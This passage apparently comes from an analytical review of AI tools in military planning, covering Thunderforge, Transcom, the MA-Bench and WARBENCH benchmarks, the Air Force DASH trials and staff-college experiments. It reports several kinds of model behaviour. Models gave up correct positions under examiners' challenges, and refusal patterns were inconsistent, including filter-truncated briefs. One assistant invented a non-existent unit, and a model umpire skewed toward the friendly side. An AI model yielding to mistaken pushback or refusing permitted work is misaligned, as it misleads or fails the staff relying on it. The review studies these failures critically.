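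Scale AI says that in Thunderforge, the defence company Anduril connects Scale's language model to Anduril's modelling and simulation system, and Microsoft supplies further language models. In principle this allows a checked planning loop like Kambhampati's, with the simulation testing what the model proposes. Public descriptions don't show whether the simulation's results go back to the model.

Some of the agents criticise plans instead of writing them. They examine a plan from the viewpoint of different parts of the force and flag weaknesses that the human planners may have missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. This could help a staff that has no time to test its own work. The staff would lose a few minutes to a false alarm, but might not notice an error in a plan that the AI drafted. However, the staff may wrongly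 treat a short list of criticisms as proof that nothing else is wrong.

Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. In May, its requirements director, Bob Stephenson, said the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Neither article includes results.

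Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time and mentions results from Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, applies the figure only to mission analysis. It reports that an unnamed defence research organisation found that planning teams finished this step 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

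A test with control groups is the right kind of evidence, and the result may well be true. But neither page names the organisation or gives the number of teams, and it isn't clear that the teams used Thunderforge. The advertisement also overstates the finding, since mission analysis is only one step of planning. If mission analysis took 12 hours of a 48-hour process, cutting it by 36 percent would save a little over four hours, or 9 percent of the total. If "36 percent faster" refers to speed instead of time, the saving would be about three hours.

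Before a ship moves into position to fire a missile, planners have to know whether it has enough fuel, where it will refuel and how it will reload, and each answer affects the others. Stephenson was working on this problem by March 2026 and said that INDOPACOM was trying to build workflows of agents to handle it at scale, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). The command had relied heavily on Claude and was hurrying to make its tools work with other models after the administration's ban.

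### Moving and supplying forces

The most detailed account of AI in wartime logistics comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients around the world. The command began using MSS in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). When the campaign against Iran began, the command put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations centre for the first time. Staff brought problems to these specialists, who tried to deliver a first working tool within 24 hours.

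Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described the results to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, and some are still in use. One processed incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as cables about restrictions on flights over a country. Another gave the commander a summary each morning of what had moved in the past 24 hours and how much of it was late. The app produced this summary in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours.

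This is a large saving, reported by the official in charge of the work. Samuelson gave no error rate for the summaries and didn't say whether fewer flights ran late. The language model may account for only part of the saving. Once MSS holds every flight in one place, an ordinary database report can count the late ones, probably in seconds and without making up flights. Summarising the cables is a better use of a language model because they are long texts that somebody has to read, but the model could leave out a cable reporting that an airfield is closed.

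The command's head, General Randall Reed, told reporters in April that such systems helped "speed up the development of options and decisions". At the time, the command was sending aircraft through alternative airfields and spreading out its fuel stocks. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports his remarks but gives no measurement of how much the systems helped.

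Manifest, made by the company Tagup, is a "logistics decision engine" that compares demand for parts and supplies with stocks and vendors. Users can question it through a chat interface, so it appears to be a conventional system with a language model as its interface, although Tagup hasn't published how it computes its answers. Tagup says that Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the amount of material handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". Marine forces in the Pacific are now testing whether it can reduce several days of data gathering to hours, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026).

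Those are the vendor's figures, with no published comparison group. A unit can also cut purchasing costs simply by keeping less in stock, and the resulting shortage may not appear until a war. A convincing test would run the recommended stocks through a simulated crisis and count the items that ran out.

Other AI tools for planning and supply have been deployed or funded, but no measurements of their effect have been published. Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026) reports that the Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command uses AI for logistics in the Pacific. Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit and its partners have bought tools meant to help staffs anticipate shortages. The Marine Corps has a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement with DEFCON AI. These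 contracts show that the services expect a benefit, but Mitchell's *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (2026) reports that early results have in some cases fallen short of the hype.

Missing data may limit these tools more than weak models do. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examined how AI could help resupply Army artillery units with ammunition. Planners need current figures for what each unit has left, but the standard reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the information sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. The paper concluded that getting access to the data would be harder than writing the software.

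Their proposed system, which doesn't exist yet, would keep a draft supply order up to date for a commander to review. It would plan deliveries with conventional algorithms, older than language models, like those FedEx and Amazon use for parcels. For air operations, they suggest scheduling algorithms to allocate aircraft and automatic drafting of the long orders that follow.

Armed forces outside the United States have published even less. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of MSS was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The article describes the system's use in exercises for situational awareness and decision-making, but describes no use for supplies. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), by researchers from South Korea's defence ministry, a state defence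 laboratory and Inha University, proposes a system that would cover the whole planning process. A language model would interpret orders from higher command, and wargaming models suited to each level of command would test the plans. The paper reports no trial of the design, and attributes the shortage of public evaluations of such systems to military secrecy and companies' control of their technology.

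## How well do frontier models plan without human help?

A computer can check whether a truck is overloaded more easily than whether a staff has understood its mission, because two good staffs can read the same orders and describe the problem differently. The most thorough attempt to test language models on this kind of work is MA-Bench (MA stands for mission analysis), which Scale AI released in October 2026.

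### How MA-Bench works

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ten invented crises set in real places. For each crisis, the model gets a packet of ten to twelve documents that planning experts wrote to resemble what a staff would receive, including the order from above, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The experts deliberately left some reports unconfirmed and made some figures from different offices conflict.

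The model receives the whole packet in a single prompt, with a list of twelve topics to cover, and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Nobody helps it or asks it to try again. To mark the briefs, the experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. About seven in eight describe something a sound brief should contain, and the rest describe a mistake to avoid, such as presenting a moderate-confidence intelligence assessment as fact.

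The flood case can illustrate three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a single document contains the answer, for example that supplies must arrive within three days. At the middle level, the model has to combine facts from several documents, such as the town's population and each resident's daily needs. At the highest level, no document contains the answer. For example, if the engineers sound doubtful about opening the bridge on the fourth day, a good planner would infer that the commander must soon decide whether to keep the helicopters for longer.

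Things that a brief should contain weigh 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on their importance, and mistakes weigh 9 or 5. A brief's score is the weight of the requirements it meets, minus the weight of the flagged mistakes it makes, divided by the total weight of the requirements. Suppose a crisis has requirements weighing 9, 5 and 2. A brief that meets the first and third and makes one mistake weighing 5 scores

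$$\frac{(9 + 2) - 5}{9 + 5 + 2} = \frac{6}{16} = 0.375$$

A perfect brief scores 1, and a bad enough one scores below zero.

The test produced more than 1,000 briefs, so the researchers used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to mark them. They gave it each brief and the marking scheme, which includes the correct answers, but not the original documents.

### What the models found and missed

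The researchers tested twenty models and collected at least three briefs from each for every crisis. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, counting each avoided mistake as a right answer. Excluding avoided mistakes, it met 59 percent of the requirements.

The table shows twelve of the twenty models. The researchers list six of these as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

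| Model | Open-weight | Score | Requirements met | Flagged mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | no | 0.574 | 59% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | no | 0.540 | 55% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 0.514 | 53% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | yes | 0.505 | 52% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 0.485 | 49% | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 0.481 | 51% | 5.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | yes | 0.434 | 44% | 3.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | yes | 0.430 | 45% | 3.9 |
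| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 0.428 | 46% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes | 0.359 | 37% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 0.340 | 36% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 0.302 | 32% | 4.5 |

Most scores have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the order of neighbours in the table means little.

Overall, the models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated, 49 percent of those that needed synthesis and 33 percent of those that needed inference. They did best at listing what the staff must and must not do (72 percent) and worst at working out what the commander needs to know before each decision (31 percent).

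In Gulf Guardian, one of the crises, a brief by Claude Opus 5 missed an important inference. The United States is protecting civilians in Cuba, and a good brief should explain how this would weaken the regime's main source of power. The model's brief listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence about killings in another, but it never explained that protecting civilians would loosen the regime's control over them and make it harder for the regime to blame others.

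The same brief also missed a much easier detail, the names, given in one document, of seven governments that had offered help or were willing to receive refugees. It cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Another of Claude's briefs on the same crisis named all seven, so a staff that runs the model only once may get a worse brief than a second run would have produced.

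About 60 percent of the failures were omissions like these, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. These figures are rough, because the failures were sorted with a simple keyword search that left 28 percent unclassified. An officer who looks up every sentence in a brief will find few errors but won't see what is missing. To notice that, the officer has to know the documents well, and reading them takes much of the time the model was supposed to save.

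The judge also flagged an average of three to five mistakes in each brief, about two of them in the most serious category. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked fifth overall because it left out more than the leaders did. A staff that plans to check a brief for gaps might reasonably prefer it to a model that leaves out less but makes more mistakes.

The researchers ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and more effort did not consistently improve performance. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by about 0.08 from low to high, while GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

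Removing the word limit helped more. The average model gained about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first with a score of 0.699. The models could therefore produce some of the missing material but failed to fit it into a brief of normal length. But longer briefs take more time to read, and GPT-6 Astra's tripled in length for a gain of 0.078.

### How much do the scores mean?

A score of 62 percent is not necessarily poor, because nobody knows how a human staff would score. The planners in the study graded briefs but didn't write any, because a brief takes a planning team a week or more. A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal reports the closest human comparison, an exercise in which a staff took about five hours to do mission analysis and a team of AI agents took two.

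A perfect score may also be impossible for anyone. Gulf Guardian's marking scheme has 165 items, most of them requirements, so a 3,000-word brief could give each only about 20 words. A good staff officer might deliberately leave out the seven governments to make room for something else. Human-written briefs on the same packets would show how much of the missing 38 percent is due to the models' weaknesses and how much to the length of the marking scheme.

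The experts also disagreed about the marking. Four planners with formal training in joint operations each judged the same 190 items, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time, and its verdicts matched the panel's about as well as a fifth planner's would. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did the marking, they ranked the models in nearly the same order but gave higher scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

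The count of mistakes is less certain than either. In the most serious category, a majority of the planners agreed on 22 verdicts. The published percentages imply that the planners found the mistake in two of these and the judge found it in ten. The researchers attribute the gap to confusing wording, since a "pass" on these items means the brief made the mistake. They corrected thirteen items before the main test, but the count of three to five mistakes per brief may still be too high.

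MA-Bench also covers only one planning step in one country's doctrine, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model drafts courses of action.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. It leads the Thunderforge project for the Pentagon, and its January 2026 plan for using AI agents in military planning, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), argues that the future lies in networks of agents and not in larger models alone. A finding that single models leave out a lot helps the company make that case. But Scale AI has published the packets, the marking scheme and every brief, so other researchers can check the results. Future models may also train on the published answers, which would make the test less reliable. MA-Bench can mark briefs from teams of agents too, but the published test includes none, so it provides no evidence that agents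 would do better.

### Refusals and open-weight models

Claude Fable 5.1 scored low because its developer's content filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs mid-sentence: all five on one crisis and four of the five on another. The researchers scored the incomplete briefs as they stood because they judged that a system that declines two crises in ten is less useful to a planner. Without those nine briefs, its score rises from 0.428 to 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5. No other model in the test had a brief cut off this way.

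How often a model refuses depends heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all its briefs in MA-Bench, but it refused 10 percent of the scenarios in *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on past battles. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent, and the three large open-weight models refused between 3 and 5 percent. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A planner could hardly predict that pattern from how dangerous a task is. Companies may also supply armed forces with versions that have different filters, so refusal rates for the public models may not apply to those versions.

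The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.07 below the best model overall and slightly above GPT-6 Astra. A force that can't use the leading American models would therefore lose fairly little on this test, but it would lose much more if it needed a model small enough to run on a laptop. In WARBENCH, the three small models scored no higher than 0.41 on any type of scenario, while the large open-weight models scored between 0.51 and 0.88.

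### Battles, maps and an oral exam

WARBENCH comes closer than MA-Bench to testing the military actions in a plan. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names. Language models scored each answer on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of its own forces. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.94 in open country but 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were fairly even and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other.

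The decline appeared in all nine models and is probably real, but it's unclear whether human planners would show a smaller decline. The marking is also weaker than in MA-Bench, because the three judge models were among the nine tested and so marked their own work.

Military plans depend on terrain and distance, and several reports suggest that language models handle these badly. Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, said that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. His brigade used them for mission analysis and writing orders but not for developing courses of action. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that Donovan, a Scale AI product, had similar weaknesses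 in calculation and geography.

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform to draft courses of action for a battalion. They trained a model further on military manuals and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it misread data, gave inconsistent answers and couldn't reliably work with the graphics that tactical plans need. Further training on doctrine evidently doesn't solve those problems.

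The scores in *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reflect a limit on steps more than the models' ability to read maps. The study gave four models 60 questions about the maps and orders for a training operation. GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored highest, at 58 percent, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 22 percent. The researchers had limited each model to ten steps per question to save money, and Claude often used up its steps describing what it was about to do. GPT-4o also did better on the hardest questions (75 percent) than on the easiest (40 percent), because models tended to guess at easy-looking questions without opening the files.

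Knowledge of strategy seems to be a smaller problem. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four models the oral exam that senior officers take after their core courses. All four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students. However, eight is a small number of examiners, and they knew they were talking to an AI.

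When an examiner challenged a model in the follow-up questions, the model gave way instead of defending its position. A staff officer with a mistaken objection could talk such a model out of a correct warning. Boyce and colleagues also describe a wargame in which an AI system failed to point planners towards Taiwan, a critical factor, because the scenario documents didn't mention it. They link their results to wargames by Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, in which models failed to infer the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. MA-Bench's low pass rate for inference is consistent with that finding.

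Plans can also be tested in simulation. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single-step language model with a team of agents that explored routes, assessed the situation, wrote the plan and checked it against fixed rules. In the simulator, the team improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the cost of operations by 41.7 percent. The opponent predicted important movements and reacted to them, unlike the mostly passive enemy in the 2024 test of COA-GPT. This is the best evidence here that a team of agents can plan better than a single model, but the designers tested their own system in their own simulator and did not compare it with human planners. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) also tests plans against an opponent that adapts, but its developers have not yet tried it on live language models or had experts validate it.

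### Why a good score is not uplift

A benchmark measures what a model produces alone, so it doesn't show uplift, which depends on what the model adds to a staff's work. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a benchmark by finding 60 of 100 important points, and a staff would find 70 by itself. If the model's 60 include 20 that the staff missed, the two together could find 90. If the staff already had all 60, the model adds no new points and gives the staff more to read.

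People also have to notice good advice and have time to use it. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested this for CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Ten CAE employees without military experience had to protect a simulated site from intruders and other threats, and deal with false alarms. Each did this under light and heavy workloads, with and without a language-model assistant that suggested what to do next and answered questions.

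The researchers judged most of the assistant's advice credible, although it once offered an armed unit that didn't exist. The advice still didn't improve results. Under the heavy workload, participants resolved 41 percent of threats with the assistant and 42 percent without it. The share they investigated fell from 84 percent without the assistant to 67 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation, which may explain these results.

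Experienced officers might have done better. The assistant used OpenAI models that are now old, and it had no access to the units' positions. The task may also have been too simple to need much advice. But a more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix the main problem, since users would still have to read dense text while threats appeared elsewhere on the screen.

### Testing agents

Armed forces have few established ways to test whether a planning agent is good enough to use. Most AI benchmarks reflect commercial work such as coding, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. A company can put a price on a solved software problem, but a military plan has to balance the mission against the risk to the force as intelligence changes.

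Agents make this harder because they can change after the test. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices and concluded that the features that make agents useful weaken all eight. These include the assumptions that testers can describe in advance what a system might do, that the system will stay the same, that parts which work separately will work together, and that a person can supervise it.

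An agent that saves notes can plan differently after it has been tested. For example, an agent might pass its tests in May and then, while helping to plan flood relief, save a note that the northern bridge is closed. If the bridge reopened in July, the agent might still send trucks the long way round because of that note. A fresh copy of the same agent at another headquarters would produce a different plan, even though nobody had updated either copy. The May test results would still be accurate for the agent as it was tested, but the first headquarters' copy would have changed since then.

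Errors can also build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 67 percent of the time, if errors are independent. In practice they aren't, because the agent uses the result of one step in the next. Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times and examine the steps as well as the final plan.

Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims if the methods mature. A tester might show that an agent works for a defined set of missions, that other software blocks forbidden actions, or that the agent's plans vary by a known amount between runs. Test results would need an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

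Their argument is convincing but mostly theoretical. The researchers didn't test any agents, and classified programmes may already have better methods than the public documents describe. They also left open whether an officer can supervise an agent effectively, a question that would require experiments with people.

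## Do military staffs plan faster or better with AI?

Most published figures on how AI affects military planners come from US Air Force experiments and trials at two American staff colleges. The software was much faster than people at individual tasks. The evidence on quality is mixed, and few of the trials can show what a language model added.

### Seven-fold, 400-fold and 97 percent

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series tests software for battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. This is closer to the work of a headquarters cell controlling the current fight than to a two-day planning process, so the results are measured in minutes.

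An Air Force model breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the three sprints in 2025 covered one of those 13 decisions. In the flood case, the first sprint would cover whether a drifting boat warrants a rescue, the second which helicopter to send, and the third what fuel, escort and timing the flight needs.

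DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how each two-week sprint works. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at their home stations while software developers watch. The developers then write programs to help, try them in similar scenarios and revise them on the battle managers' advice.

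DASH-1, held in April 2025, comes closest to measuring uplift, because the Air Force compared battle managers' performance with the new software to their own earlier performance without it. Average decision time fell sevenfold, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. But the battle managers always worked without the software first and then faced a similar scenario with it, so practice probably explains some of the gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gain.

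In DASH-2, in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon system for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with Anthropic's model) told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out the difference per option, which in seconds is

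$$\frac{960 / 3}{8 / 10} = \frac{320}{0.8} = 400$$

The Air Force's own figure was much lower. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the software made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. One battle manager put the time without AI at about 10 minutes, not 16. The published accounts don't explain why these figures differ. The sixteen-fold figure may include the time a person took to choose an option, which would make it more useful.

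Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That is far more than anyone could read, so the benefit depends on whether the software ranks good options first.

Some of the options in DASH-2 wouldn't have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. A person would have thought of the weather without being told to, but the Air Force hadn't given some of the programs any weather data, according to the commander of the squadron that hosts the sprints.

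Ohlund said that the software's error rate was similar to people's. He estimated that a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Even with equal error rates, the software's options need more checking, because a crew that writes its own plan considers many of the problems while writing it. If a battle manager takes one minute to check each of the ten options, the time per option rises from 0.8 seconds to about 61, and the 400-fold advantage shrinks to about fivefold.

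In September 2025, DASH-3 produced the most impressive result on quality. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 percent of them viable. The best program took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its courses of action were viable, according to Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Ohlund gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and they forgot or misremembered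 some of it. If forgetting was the main problem, a good searchable database might have helped them nearly as much as AI did.

The company behind the best program had cleaned up all the data and reworked every spreadsheet and written description so that its software could use them. The program's one-minute time doesn't include this work. A headquarters that receives new orders in a crisis would have to repeat it or accept worse results.

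The 97 percent is also the result for the best of about half a dozen programs, while the 48 percent is for all the people combined. The highest score in a group tends to exaggerate a program's quality because it partly reflects luck. If six equally good programs each had an 80 percent chance of producing a viable option, and evaluators marked 20 options from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 91 percent. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but the typical program was presumably worse than the winner, and the Air Force's account doesn't give the programs' average.

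The result is still relevant to real wars, where people face unfamiliar problems under stress. It supports the claim that well-prepared software can beat non-specialists at such problems, but it doesn't show that software would beat an experienced crew at its usual job. Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for operational use.

It also compares software with people, so it doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have the software with people who don't. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the options "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If crews had to finish or correct the options, the comparison should include the time that took.

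### Why a fast step may barely shorten the whole

Producing courses of action was one of 13 steps. How much the whole process gains depends on the step's share of the total time, $f$, and on how many times faster the step becomes, $s$:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

The first term in the denominator is the time taken by the unchanged steps, and the second is the time the faster step now takes. In computer design, this relationship is called Amdahl's law. Because the Air Force accounts give no times for the other steps, every row of the table except the last assumes that all 13 steps take equally long.

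| What the software speeds up | $f$ | $s$ | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 13 | 1/13 | 10 | 1.07 |
| One step of 13 | 1/13 | 400 | 1.08 |
| Three steps of 13 | 3/13 | 5.5 | 1.23 |
| Three steps of 13 | 3/13 | 400 | 1.30 |
| One step that takes half the time | 1/2 | 400 | 2.00 |

If a process has thirteen equally long steps, making one of them 400 times faster makes the whole process about 8 percent faster. Making that step ten times faster would achieve almost as much, because the other twelve steps would already take up nearly all the time. The gain would disappear if having ten options instead of three doubled the length of one later step.

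The formula describes how long one problem takes from start to finish. When many problems are waiting for the same overworked person, speeding up that person's step can also clear the queue, so the formula can greatly understate the benefit. Several battle managers complained about this kind of backlog, so the benefit in a busy operations room could exceed 8 percent.

The Air Force has since begun to link steps. In May 2026 it held a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which combined the decisions from the first three sprints. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

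Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier the crew had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). If the three steps became 5.5 times faster and took equal shares of the time, the whole process would be 23 percent faster. But this is one officer's account, and the crew had practised for a week in between. Participants also helped to improve the tools they were evaluating, which may have made their evaluations more generous.

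According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early trends matched the previous sprints but analysis of the data was continuing. Another DASH followed in July. Researchers collected data on participants' workload, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports no figures for speed or quality.

### Did the Air Force's tools use language models?

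The company Raft announced that it had taken part in DASH with two linked products, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. One combines data, agents and language models. Raft says the other, which it calls the decision engine, responded correctly to hostile formations 99 percent of the time in under two seconds. The announcement doesn't make clear whether a language model had any part in those decisions.

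The Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies in DASH-2. A program that produces 6,000 ranked solutions in an hour probably relies heavily on conventional search, and Ohlund's "single algorithm fix" also sounds like a change to ordinary code. After DASH-3, Ohlund warned that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools used language models. He also said his team had seen no hallucinations (false model output stated as fact).

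No published source links the 97 percent figure to a language model. The DASH figures are therefore evidence about AI-supported software in general and can't show how much a frontier model would help the same crews.

### Two students against fourteen

A trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where mid-career officers learn staff work, used language models. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Skyler Kepley, compares two teams doing mission analysis for the same scenario. One team of fourteen students worked in the usual way. The other team, of two students, built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, using models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

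The students divided the work among four agents. The first read the orders and doctrine and listed tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. The second analysed the enemy and the terrain, and the third combined their work into statements of the problem and the mission. The fourth made the slides without access to the original documents, so it could not notice what the others had left out. The finished brief lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced these gaps to the agents' instructions.

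The two students finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. The fourteen took about five. (The parts that Weist and Kepley list for the larger team add up to 5.5 hours.) In labour, the difference is much wider:

$$2 \times 2 = 4 \text{ person-hours} \qquad 14 \times 5 = 70 \text{ person-hours}$$

The smaller team therefore used about a seventeenth of the labour, but Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on graphics. The agents could describe an obstacle or an enemy position in words but couldn't draw it on a map, so the section on enemy and terrain scored only 30 percent.

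If producing the missing 40 percent by hand took 40 percent of the 70 person-hours, a staff would spend 28 person-hours on it and 32 in total, which is still less than half of 70. The true saving could be smaller, because maps may take more work than text and someone would have to check the agents' output. It could also be larger with current models, which are better than GPT-4.1 at making graphics.

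The 60 percent score measures how closely the agents' brief matched the human version, not how good the brief was. An exact match scored 100, so the agents could lose marks for doing something better. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

The more serious flaw is that the teams differed in size as well as in tools. Members of a fourteen-person staff spend many of their hours in meetings and waiting for one another's work. Two students without agents might also have needed far fewer than 70 person-hours, though they would probably have taken longer than two hours, but the experiment included no such team. It also had only one team of each kind, and the larger one had some AI support, which Weist and Kepley describe as minimal.

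Arguing over the problem during those 70 hours of work may also have given the fourteen officers an understanding of the situation that a brief doesn't show, and they could draw on it when the plan started to go wrong. Two officers who had read the agents' summary might not have that understanding, and the other twelve would know only what was in the brief.

### A language model as umpire

In a related trial at the Command and General Staff College, a language model acted as umpire in a staff's wargame. The staff described each move, and the model estimated the losses on both sides.

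Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that when the students' request listed every friendly action in detail, the model consistently favoured the friendly side. For the second course of action, they ran two agents side by side, and the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave outcomes the staff found more realistic. A long list of friendly actions with no matching list for the enemy may make the friendly side look stronger. An officer who wanted a favourable result could unintentionally get one this way.

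In one turn, the model estimated that a friendly battalion would keep 75 percent of its strength against a larger defending force. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation cited the air and artillery support, which was listed as fully available. The staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the estimate fell to 55 percent when both kinds were weak.

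It was useful to find that assumption, whatever the right number was. The article concludes that the repeat runs proved the model's logic sound, but they show only that its estimate responds sensibly when the inputs change. An umpire who is always 20 points too optimistic would also lower the estimate when support gets weaker. To check the 75 percent itself, the staff would have needed a validated combat simulation or results from comparable battles. The trial also had no group that played the wargame without the model, so it can't show whether the model improved speed or quality.

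### When do officers choose to use it?

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College instead studied when officers choose to use a language model. A small number of students had access to a model during four planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students used the tool mostly in the early steps of planning, especially mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu attribute this to that step's need for many new ideas, which later steps narrow down. Students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, but they had chosen to continue, so they may have been more skilled or more enthusiastic.

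Students also used the model mostly outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he was assigned to supply or information planning. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often found that its answers repeated what they already knew.

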